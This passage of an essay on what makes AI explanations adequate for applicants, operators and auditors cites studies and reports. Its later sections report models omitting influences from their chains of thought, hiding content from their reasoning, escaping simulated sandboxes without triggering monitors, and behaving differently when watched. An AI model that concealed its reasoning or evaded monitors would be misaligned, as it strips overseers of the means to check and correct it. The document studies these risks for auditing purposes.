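Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act do not bind anyone yet, because they are among the postponed rules for high-risk systems. For AI built into certain regulated products, the postponement lasts until 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

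### Do explanations help operators catch errors?

The moral and legal arguments assume that operators can use an explanation to recognise a bad recommendation. Researchers have tested this assumption in controlled experiments, and the early results were discouraging.

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw 17 cases, five of them without advice. The other 12 came with a recommendation attributed to a machine-learning model, but the researchers had chosen the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong. Some recommendations had no explanation. Others had an empty one (that the advice was based on the patient's diagnostic codes), a list of four features of the patient's history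 that had supposedly contributed, or relevant rules of thumb for prescribing. Clinicians scored 1 for choosing a drug that a panel of five experts had rated a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one.

| Advice shown | Mean accuracy | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.357 | 3.67 |
| Correct, all explanation types | 0.384 | 3.65 |
| Wrong, no explanation | 0.298 | 3.60 |
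| Wrong, empty explanation | 0.311 | 3.65 |
| Wrong, list of patient features | 0.262 | 3.67 |
| Wrong, prescribing rules | 0.327 | 3.57 |

Correct advice did not significantly improve accuracy, and wrong advice reduced it. Overall, clinicians with advice scored 0.356, almost the same as they scored alone, while following every recommendation would have scored 0.667. Clinicians did worst when wrong advice came with a list of patient features, the only type of explanation with a statistically significant drop from unaided accuracy. The differences between explanations were not significant, so the experiment does not prove that wrong advice was more harmful with the list than with no explanation. None of the explanations in this experiment reliably protected clinicians from wrong advice.

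The clinicians' accuracy fell by about a quarter when they had the wrong advice and the list of features, but they were just as confident as they were on their own. Clinicians who said they knew more about machine learning were more confident and found the recommendations more helpful, but they were less accurate.

Jacobs and colleagues made the clinicians' task unusually hard by telling them that each recommendation came from a different model, so they couldn't learn how reliable any model was. The clinicians had to judge each recommendation from the explanation and their own knowledge, without the information about failures that Berz and the AI Act would give them.

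Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but only where the AI was more accurate than both the people and the human-AI teams. In that situation, anything that persuades people to accept more of the AI's answers will improve their results. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants, on three sets of tasks. Working with the AI improved people's performance, but adding explanations gave no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

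An invented example shows how persuasion can be mistaken for understanding. Suppose software gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 80 are right. Without explanations, operators accept 70% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 85% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 56 | 68 |
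| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 66 | 74 |

The explanations raised the operators' accuracy by 8 points but made them worse at catching errors. The company would get even more decisions right, 80 in total, if it removed the operators altogether. A study that reported only overall accuracy would count the explanations as a success, even though they weakened the safeguard the operators were there to provide.

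### The larger body of evidence

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

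Who was better at the task mattered much more. Where people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, operators' own skill may help them catch errors more than any explanation does, and they will find this harder as software becomes better than they are at the task.

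Those experiments mostly predate today's generative AI. The same researchers have since built an automated review of newer studies, in which AI agents find the papers and extract the results. Its October 2026 edition, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) describe in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, which includes language models. Overall, people with AI still outperform people alone (g = 0.53) and still do worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allow the second comparison.

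The finding on explanations has changed. In the newer studies, working with an AI improved people's results more when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). This is the best recent evidence in favour of explanations, but it does not show that they help operators catch errors. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory because the studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The studies' outcomes also mix accuracy with speed and creative quality. Explanations would also produce a gain over people working alone if they simply persuaded people to accept more answers from an AI that was usually right, as in the invented example.

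### When an explanation is worth checking

Explanations can raise acceptance of wrong outputs because they usually present only the case in favour. The four patient features in the antidepressant experiment came from the patient's own history, so a clinician who checked them against the file would have found no errors. The list omitted reasons against the recommended drug, such as its being a poor choice for someone with heart disease. Clinicians could compare prescribing rules with the patient's condition, and they were most accurate on wrong advice when shown those rules, though the difference was too small to be reliable.

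Checking also takes effort. An operator has a reason to check an output if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the check will reveal an error, L is what the error would cost the operator, and c is the cost of checking. A good explanation lowers c by pointing to something that is quick to verify, or helps the operator see which cases have a high p. A bad one makes p seem lower and leaves c where it was.

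Suppose the loan officer's screen shows that one fewer late payment would have reversed the refusal. He can check the two recorded late payments against the bank's account records in a few minutes. If the screen instead shows that time at an address predicts repayment, he has no practical way to test the claim, and the explanation can only reassure him. In the FDA's example, cancer software supplies the studies behind its ranking, so a clinician who has time to read them can also check the basis for the ranking.

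Real stakes should make operators more careful than volunteers in an experiment. The clinicians who chose antidepressants received a 20-dollar gift card and could not harm anyone. In the 2026 analysis, people recruited through online piecework platforms benefited less from AI than other participants did. Lower stakes may explain the difference, but less expertise could explain it equally well.

An operator's reason to check a decision depends on how a mistake would affect him, which may differ from how it would affect the person the decision is about. A loan officer may have to answer for a borrower who defaults but never hear again from a good applicant whom the bank refused, which gives him a stronger reason to check approvals than refusals. His understanding of the AI's decisions protects applicants only if the bank also gives him a reason to use it.

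### Testing operators instead of asking them

If the explanation is meant to let operators stop wrong outputs, the standard should measure whether they stop them. Asking operators whether they feel informed would not have revealed the problem in the antidepressant experiment.

A bank could give its loan officers past applications whose correct outcome it knows, and plant errors in some of them, such as a late payment that belongs to another customer. Some officers would see the explanations and others only the scores. The bank would then count how many wrong and how many right outputs each group rejected. It needs both figures because an officer who rejected everything would catch every error. It should keep the errors fairly rare and the time limits realistic, since officers who expect a mistake in every third file will be more alert than usual.

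If the explanations do not help, the bank might do better to change the officers' task than to reword the explanations. Officers could verify the records used to calculate the score instead of approving the score. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though again it did not prove that this division caused the improvement.

Herbert's job is harder to test, because nobody knows who the best applicant was. His company could rig a practice system to mark down graduates of historically Black colleges and see whether managers notice. A manager who handles only a few such applications might well miss it, since the explanation could look reasonable in each one.

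## The case for the auditor's understanding

A refused applicant sees one decision and a manager like Herbert sees a handful, so neither can tell whether the software treats similar people differently. Auditors can find out by running thousands of applications through it and comparing the results. People who want the auditor's understanding to set the standard argue that an explanation nobody can check is only an assertion by the organisation that wrote it. In their view, an explanation is adequate if an independent expert could establish whether it is true, and inadequate if not, however clear it is.

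*Slave to the Algorithm?* (Edwards and Veale, 2017) made an early version of this case. Edwards and Veale feared that the search for a right to explanation in EU data protection law would encourage a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information but gain no real control. They compared it to online consent, where people accept privacy policies they have no time to read. Most people also lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation of a complex model. Edwards and Veale suspected that simplified explanations would work worst for people with unusual circumstances, who may be the most likely to ask for them, though they knew of no research on this. They put more hope in measures that do not depend on individual complaints, such as impact assessments and certification.

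### A lie that fits one case

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) uses a nightclub bouncer as an analogy for a company that explains its own decisions. A bouncer who turns a man away because of his skin colour will not admit it, and might blame the man's shoes instead. The man is wearing those shoes and was turned away, so nothing he observes contradicts the bouncer.

Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a company can always hide discrimination when it explains a decision to a customer who cannot see its model. The company makes its discriminatory decision, then builds a second model that does not discriminate but gives this customer the same result, and explains that model instead. For a yes-or-no decision, half of all possible non-discriminatory rules would work, because each has an exact opposite that is also non-discriminatory, and one of the two must give the result the customer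 received.

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because she was born abroad, but tells her that it refuses everyone with a debt ratio above 35%. Her ratio is 40%, so the explanation fits. Someone can expose the lie only by finding an applicant who was born in the country, has an otherwise identical file and got the loan. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such people an incoherent pair, and prove that at least one possible pair exists whenever a model's decisions depend on a forbidden feature. Campaigners have long tested nightclub bouncers this way, by sending people who differ only in the colour of their skin.

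Finding a pair can take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers and treated four features as forbidden: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. They then gave each of 50 customers the forbidden features of each of the other 49 in turn. Swapping all four features at once changed 4.25% of the decisions, but swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%.

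If a proportion p of random pairs is incoherent, the chance of missing them all in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To reduce that chance to 1%, a tester would need about 107 pairs at the higher rate and about 1,700 at the lower one. (Le Merrer and Trédan give larger numbers, 160 and 2,555.) An applicant can't send her bank 107 versions of her application, and a company can block anyone who tries. Auditors with access to the model can easily test even 1,700 pairs.

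Paired tests detect only direct use of a forbidden feature. They would miss the invented bank's address rule, which counts against recent migrants even though the formula doesn't include birthplace.

### A choice of true explanations

A bank can also mislead an applicant without lying to her. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes settings where everybody wants the most revealing explanation from those where interests conflict. A company that makes software for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to understand the software. A bank that has refused an applicant knows she may use its explanation against it, so it has a reason to pick one that is hard to contest. If she dealt with the bank for years, she might discover this and stop trusting it, but most applicants get a single letter.

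When a model is complex, the bank has many explanations to choose from. Using a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. They also used four attribution methods to explain one prediction of a person's income. One method gave a lot of weight to age, while another ranked capital gains first. The bank can also choose the comparison group, and that choice changed the main reason for the invented applicant's refusal.

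The choice of model also affects the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. Bordt and colleagues also trained a classifier on breast cancer data, where it reached 96% accuracy, and trained the same classifier again on random labels. The explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart, although the second had learned nothing about recognising cancer.

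They conclude that an examiner should ignore the company's explanations. She has to be able to run the model even to check that an explanation has something to do with it, and once she can run it, she can test it directly for discrimination, using data she chooses.

That is good advice for an examiner, but an applicant can still use a letter to check the facts the bank holds about her. She cannot check the bank's account of how its model used those facts. Bordt and colleagues also limit their criticism to post-hoc explanations of complex models, and expect much of it not to apply to simple models like the invented bank's formula.

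### How much one explanation rules out

An honest bank faces a problem too, because a true explanation of one decision may reveal almost nothing about a complex model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise. As far as the applicant knows, the bank could be using any of a set of models. The decision she receives rules out every model that would have decided differently. If the explanation rules out none of the rest, Günther and colleagues call it trivial. An example of a faithful but trivial explanation is "We refused you because your score was too low."

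Eliminating a few odd models is not enough to make an explanation informative. The remaining set also has to be less flexible than before, which Günther and colleagues measure by its Rademacher complexity. To calculate this, pick n random applicants x₁ to xₙ and toss a coin for each, so that σᵢ is +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then find the model f in the set F whose outputs best match the coin tosses, and average the result over many repetitions:

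Rₙ(F) = average of [ the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) for any f in F ]

If a set of models can match any pattern of coin tosses, models in that set could make almost any decision about other applicants. An explanation is informative if it reduces how well the set can match random tosses.

A simple function shows how a true explanation can fail the test. Suppose that only income varies, and the bank tells the applicant, who earns 28,000 euros and scored 298, that at her income the score rises at a rate of 3 points per extra thousand euros. If x is income in thousands, both of these rules fit what she knows:

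- Rising rule: score = 298 + 3(x − 28)
- Falling rule: score = 298 − (x − 28) + 0.04 sin(100(x − 28))

Both rules give 298 at her income, and both have a slope of exactly 3 there, since the falling rule's slope is −1 + 0.04 × 100. But the falling rule's sine term never moves the score by more than 0.04 points, and otherwise its score falls as income increases. If she earned 36,000 euros, she would score 322 and get the loan under the rising rule, but would score about 290 under the falling rule.

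If she knew that the score followed a straight line, her own score and the slope would tell her the whole rule. Only one model would remain possible, so the Rademacher complexity would be zero. If the score can have small ripples, the explanation rules out some models but leaves the rest just as flexible, because a ripple at 28,000 euros can produce the right slope without changing anyone else's score.

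The falling rule is contrived, but Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several common kinds of explanation besides slopes, and show which additional guarantees would make those explanations informative.

| Explanation | When it is uninformative | What would make it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the applicant's own values | The model could be any smooth function | A limit on how steep the slopes are and how fast they change |
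| Shapley values | The model could be a decision tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
| A rule such as "debt ratio above 35%" | The rule has exceptions and the tree could have any depth | A guarantee that the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | It is just one altered application that would pass, and the model could be very complex | A guarantee that no smaller change would pass |

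Most of these guarantees concern other applicants as well as the one who gets the letter. The bouncer's story about shoes is also about other people. It implies that he turns away everyone in such shoes, so one person who gets in wearing them proves it false. But an applicant cannot verify a guarantee about people she has never met, and if the bank adds one to its letter, she has to take it on trust. Somebody with access to the model has to test it, so even an explanation written for her depends on an auditor.

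Collecting more letters would not necessarily help because, as Günther and colleagues note, a set of explanations is uninformative if each explanation in it is uninformative. They find it hard to imagine that today's post-hoc methods are suitable for audits or for the AI Act unless the provider adds such guarantees.

Günther and colleagues' definition measures what an explanation reveals about the model, which is not always what the applicant needs. A counterfactual about her late payments may rule out very few models and still help her correct a false record. They reply that they want to judge explanation methods, which nobody can do by looking at each explanation in isolation. This is a fair reply on behalf of auditors, but it does not show that the applicant's letter is worthless to her.

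### When a language model explains itself

If a bank used a language model to assess applications, it could ask the model for its reasons for each refusal. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor would want to know whether this text describes what produced the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought reveal what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, but the method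 shows why the auditor has an advantage. Someone who read only the response to the hinted question would have seen a plausible argument for the answer, and only an auditor who ran the question both ways could tell that the argument left out the hint's influence.

Reading a model's reasoning is still useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several organisations, recommended it alongside other safety measures, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and might stop working as developers change how they build models.

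Newer evidence supports the warning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended (*Technical primer*, 2026). In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind that announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

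One of those properties is a model's need to write out its working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much without writing it down could leave the decisive step of a credit assessment out of its explanation, and a reader would see no gap.

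AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled to do it consistently over tens of thousands of words. These tests show what models can do when instructed, and AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

In another experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. An automated monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI was testing a version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most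 complicated actions, but auditors who can see only a model's actions may still miss a lot.

To avoid relying on a language model's reasons, Leonelli (2026) proposes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that the model should only extract facts from documents, such as a benefit claimant's income and employment status. A Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts affect which others and with what probabilities, would then determine whether the claimant qualifies. Experts would specify the network in advance, so an auditor could inspect the actual reasoning and a claimant could challenge a particular step. Leonelli admits that nobody can yet reliably translate ordinary language into the network's categories. If the language model misread a seasonal worker as permanently employed, the network's calculations would be valid but based on a false fact.

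### Explanations that only another AI can read

Auditors could look inside a language model instead of relying on what it writes. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal activity represents. Anthropic's team long aimed to explain completely how models work, but that has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

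Tools with more modest aims may still help auditors. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, and says that such techniques make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Lindsey argues that improving, evaluating and deploying tools that inspect models' internal activity directly becomes more urgent as models leave more of their reasoning unwritten. Such tools can also help people investigate incidents, where they often need to know what influenced a model when it acted.

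Another tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards noisy data and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. They call this work preliminary. Auditors who used both versions on the same model might get different readings, so they would need to know how often each one errs.

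If one AI translates another's internal activity into words, in effect only the translating AI can read that activity. People have to rely on the translation, which is itself an explanation and could be unfaithful.

This need not rule out such translations. Courts accept blood tests that no judge could perform, because laboratories have tried them on samples with known contents. Auditors could test an AI translator in the same way. They could train 100 credit models, give half of them a hidden penalty for applicants born abroad, and count how many the translator identified correctly. If it then reported such a penalty in a real bank's model, they could check the report without having to trust the translator, by running pairs of applications that differed only in birthplace.

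An explanation that only another AI can read can be adequate for an auditor if people can measure the errors in that AI's translation and independently test its important findings. The translation is not enough on its own, especially when the same company built both AIs, because they may share the same faults. The hardest case is a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances. Auditors may be unable to recreate those circumstances to confirm a warning, and the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that the model behaves well.

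### What access auditors need

Auditors can do none of this without access to the system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues distinguish several levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets them examine the model's weights and internal activity, and retrain it to see what it can be made to do. They may also need outside-the-box access, which covers training data, documentation, code and the developer's own test results.

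Auditors can run paired tests and compare refusal rates with black-box access, but they need white-box access to use interpretability tools, which rely on the model's internal activity. White-box access also makes it easier to search for rare failures, because auditors can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to an input would most affect the output.

Auditors who can only send queries also have to trust that the system answering them is the one customers face. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and to control pollution fully only during them. A bank could similarly send an auditor's queries to a model with fewer faults than the one it uses for customers. Some AI models could mislead auditors without anyone arranging it, since AISI found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

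Bordt and colleagues point out that even an examiner with the source code and training data cannot show that one of several reasonable explanations is the correct one. She may also lack the staff and computing power to retrain a system that a large team built.

The AI Act gives public authorities more access than it gives anyone else. Under Article 74, those supervising high-risk systems can see the provider's documentation and the data it used to train and test the system. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. The EU has postponed the requirements they would be checking, so this power will matter little before December 2027. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, through a query interface or other technical means, including source code, and to appoint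 independent experts. Source code alone reveals little about a neural network, because what the model does depends mainly on the weights it acquires in training.

Developers sometimes give outsiders more access than ordinary customers get. Britain's AISI, for example, tested Mythos 5.2 before release and with the safeguards turned off. But access that depends on a developer's agreement is a weak basis for a standard, because having more to hide gives a developer more reason to refuse. Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse an auditor than to refuse a customer, because the law can require auditors to keep them confidential, much as companies can already show secrets to a court without making them public.

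### An explanation owed to the public

The arguments so far rest on auditors' ability to discover the truth. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar gives a political reason for explanations that reach beyond the affected person. He argues that organisations increasingly use AI to exercise power over people, and that whether this power is justified depends on how they exercise it and whether they are entitled to it, as well as on the results. A system that allocated welfare payments perfectly would still be objectionable if the people running it had no authority or followed no acceptable procedure.

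Lazar adds a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of the political community must be able to determine whether those who hold power use it legitimately and with proper authority. They cannot do this if nobody can explain how decisions are made. Those in power therefore owe the explanation to the whole community, not only to the people a decision harms. This differs from Vredenburgh's argument, which rests on each person's interest in representing herself. An applicant who gets her loan has no refusal to contest, but as a citizen she still has a stake in whether the bank's rule unfairly excludes migrants.

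Few citizens could examine a neural network, so the community needs agents to do it, and auditors are the obvious candidates. As agents, they would have to publish what they tested, what they found and what they could not establish, in terms a competent citizen could follow. Publishing only "passed" does not enable anyone else to judge whether the bank uses its power properly, even if the auditors understand the system perfectly.

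AISI's latest results include a model code-named DERWENT, which escaped undetected from the weakest sandbox in 32% of its attempts. According to 凤凰网, AISI did not disclose whose model it was. This confidentiality may persuade companies to hand over unreleased models, but it also prevents the public from questioning the company that built a model known to have this ability.

A critic might answer that a bank, as a business rather than a government, owes an account of itself only to its customers and regulators. Lazar's argument does weaken as an organisation's power shrinks. It has little force against a landlord with two flats who uses software to choose tenants, but a great deal against a credit bureau whose score can affect whether millions of people get a loan, a phone or a home.

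### Systems and individual decisions

Applicants have a more personal objection to the auditor's standard, because an auditor certifies a system and each applicant wants to know whether the decision about her was right. Suppose a bank handles 200,000 applications a year and auditors correctly find that it decides 99.5% of them properly. The bank could deserve its certificate and still treat 1,000 people wrongly, and the certificate would give none of them a reason to suspect an error. It might even hurt them if complaints staff took it as proof that they were mistaken.

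Defenders can reply that auditors can also examine individual decisions. They can run an applicant's file through the model, changing one input at a time, to see whether the bank's stated reason made the difference. They can also do this for a random sample of letters. If 2% of a bank's letters give false reasons, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The bank would not know which letters the auditors would choose, so it would have a reason to make all of them accurate, which would also benefit people whose letters nobody checked.

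The case for the auditor's understanding depends on the auditors' independence. An auditor whom the bank chooses and pays has some of the same incentives that made the bank's own explanations suspect. Public auditors, or private ones whom a regulator assigns, would be more credible, but they would need enough staff to do more than read the bank's paperwork.

It also depends on the error being somewhere auditors would look. They could rerun the application with the false late payment and find that the formula had worked as intended and that the letter described it accurately. The mistake is in the bank's record of what the applicant paid, which the auditors would have no reason to doubt unless she told them it was wrong.

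## The case for a separate standard for each audience

The loan applicant, the loan officer and the auditor can each catch errors that the others would miss, so some people conclude that none of them should set the standard for the others. On this view, an explanation is adequate only for a particular reader with a particular purpose, so the bank owes each of the three an explanation, and each explanation has to meet its own standard.

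The best argument for this view is that information one reader needs can hinder another. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) imagine a semi-autonomous car that does not slow down for a cyclist. A crash investigator needs a detailed record of everything that led to the failure. The driver needs to know immediately that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so that she can brake. The investigator's record would overwhelm her, and her warning would not contain enough detail for anyone to find the fault. A compromise between the two would probably be inadequate for both readers. Medicine already avoids such compromises by giving regulators, doctors and patients different documents about the same drug.

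### Roles, purposes and results

Three theories develop this idea, and they disagree about what determines the explanation a reader needs.

Zednik (2019) argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that a system is opaque only to somebody who lacks the relevant knowledge. To work out what people in different roles need to know, he borrows four questions from the vision scientist David Marr. The "what" question concerns which outputs the system produces from which inputs, and the "why" question concerns which facts about the world make those outputs appropriate. The "how" and "where" questions concern the program's inner workings and the parts that carry them out, and mostly interest engineers.

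A well-known and probably apocryphal story shows the difference between knowing what a model does and knowing why. A neural network was trained to tell pictures of enemy tanks from pictures of friendly ones. The friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network learned to sort the pictures by weather. Someone who knew what answers it gave, but not why, would have thought it could tell the tanks apart.

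Zednik distinguishes the bank teller who enters data from the employee who makes the decision. The teller mainly needs answers to "what" questions, for example to find a date of birth typed in the wrong format. The decision-maker, the auditor and the applicant all mainly need to know "why".

This does not fit our applicant very well. A general reason for counting late payments would not show her that the bank had counted one too many. To find that error, she needs to see the data the bank entered about her, which is closer to the teller's question, so we cannot infer from her role what she needs to ask.

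People in the same role can also want different things. In a factory case study, *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) found that machine operators at one plant wanted explanations much more often than those at another, who would probably ask only when something went wrong. Zednik acknowledges that individuals differ but leaves this aside. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) describes readers by their knowledge, goals and tasks rather than by role. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) objects that Zednik's scheme considers only what people want to know, and omits moral and social values as well as readers such as ethicists and policy-makers.

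In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) start from the purpose of the explanation. They regard understanding as an ability to draw useful conclusions. In their example, Mo understands his fridge well enough to keep food fresh, but when it breaks he wishes Jill were there, because she understands it well enough to repair it. They call a system explainable to an audience to the extent that somebody can give that audience the information it needs to draw the right conclusions for the purpose at hand.

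They turn this definition into a series of questions, which for the applicant might have these answers:

- Who is the audience, and what is the purpose? The applicant, who wants to contest a wrong refusal.
- What does she need to be able to conclude? That one late payment is false, and that correcting it would get her the loan.
- What information does she need for that? The date and source of each late payment, and the score she would have had without one of them.
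- Who has to supply it? The bank.

Purpose can also make an explanation unnecessary. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital that introduced a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had tested it and which decisions it was designed to support. They did not want it to explain the cause of a patient's sepsis, because the treatment would be the same whatever the cause.

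In this theory, the purpose is set by whoever is discussing whether the explanation is good enough, who may not be the reader or the explainer. A bank might call its letter adequate because it gives applicants the result, while a consumer group calls the same letter inadequate because nobody could use it to contest a decision. Each could be right given its own purpose. Nyrup and Robinson want to bring such disagreements into the open, but their definition does not determine which purpose the bank must serve.

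In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) start from the aims that explanations are meant to serve, such as fairness or safety. They describe a chain in which a method produces information, the information improves somebody's understanding, and that understanding helps to satisfy an aim. They collected more than 100 publications claiming that explanations serve such aims, and found that most offered no experimental evidence.

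They also distinguish knowing whether a system has a desirable property from the system having it. An explanation can show a regulator that a formula is unfair, but the formula stays unfair until somebody changes it.

The chain helps locate a failure. Suppose few applicants dispute late payments that were recorded in error. If they understand the error but the bank rejects their complaints, a better letter will not help. If the letter lists the payment dates but applicants do not notice them, the bank should rewrite it. If the dates are missing, the bank has to change the method that produces its explanations.

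The three theories lead to different judgments of a letter that lists only "late payments". Zednik could accept it as a rough answer to "why". Nyrup and Robinson would reject it if its purpose were to help the applicant contest the decision, because the applicant could not tell from it that anything was wrong. Langer and colleagues would also ask whether a better letter led to any corrections. Purpose is the best starting point of the three for a legal standard, because a court can decide what the letter is for and then check whether it contains what the applicant needs, while results depend on much that the letter's author does not control.

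### Attempts to write the rule

In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. As *The Right to Explanation in AI* summarises them, an explanation should give the reasoning behind a decision, be understandable to its intended recipient, accurately describe how the system reached its conclusion, and make the system's limits clear. Understanding and accuracy are separate principles, so a clear but false explanation fails the accuracy principle. However, the principles are voluntary and set no minimum standard for meeting them.

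IEEE 7001, a standard from an international association of engineers, grades a system's transparency separately for each group, so a high grade for investigators cannot make up for a low one for users. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) lists the groups as end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. End users might want to ask a robot "why did you do that?" or what it would do in another situation. But the standard was written for autonomous systems such as robots, and someone refused a loan does not clearly fit into any of its groups.

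*Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), by the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, takes a more flexible approach. It describes six types of explanation, covering the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the system's impact. Organisations choose which to emphasise according to setting and audience, and should document their choices. The guidance is not binding, and the regulator put it under review after Parliament changed the law on automated decisions in 2025.

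*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) suggested serving different groups with layers of explanation. The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri propose producing such layers from the impact assessments that the GDPR already requires for high-risk data processing. The layers would cover individual decisions, the whole system and its effects on groups. A bank that had to explain its system's effects on groups would find it harder to overlook how its address rule affects recent migrants.

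| Approach | What would reveal a failure | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's principles | Intended readers misunderstand the explanation, or it does not match the system | A poor explanation that passes a weak test, since NIST sets no pass mark |
| IEEE 7001 | The system lacks something the grade requires | A feature that answers "why" questions falsely or confusingly |
| UK guidance | The organisation left out a relevant type of explanation or cannot justify its choice | A well-documented letter that applicants cannot follow |
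| Kaminski and Malgieri's layers | The account of one decision does not fit the account of the system | A false fact that appears in every layer |

None of the four specifies how many readers must succeed at a task, as Europe's usual test for medicine leaflets does. So a bank could follow any of them and still not know whether its applicants can use the letters they receive.

### One refusal, written three times

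Suppose the invented bank writes a separate explanation for each reader. It sends the applicant this letter:

> We have refused your loan, application 20417. Your score was 298 and you needed 320. We counted two late payments that suppliers reported to us: an electricity bill due on 3 March and a phone bill due on 10 August. If either report is wrong, your score should have been 328, which is enough for the loan. If you tell us about a mistake, we will check it and reconsider. We also used your income (28,000 euros), your time at your address (14 months) and your debt ratio (40%). With a debt ratio of 18%, your score would have been high enough. Our score tends to overstate the risk of lending to people who moved recently. You can ask a member of staff to take this into account.

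Before the bank made its decision, the loan officer saw this on his screen:

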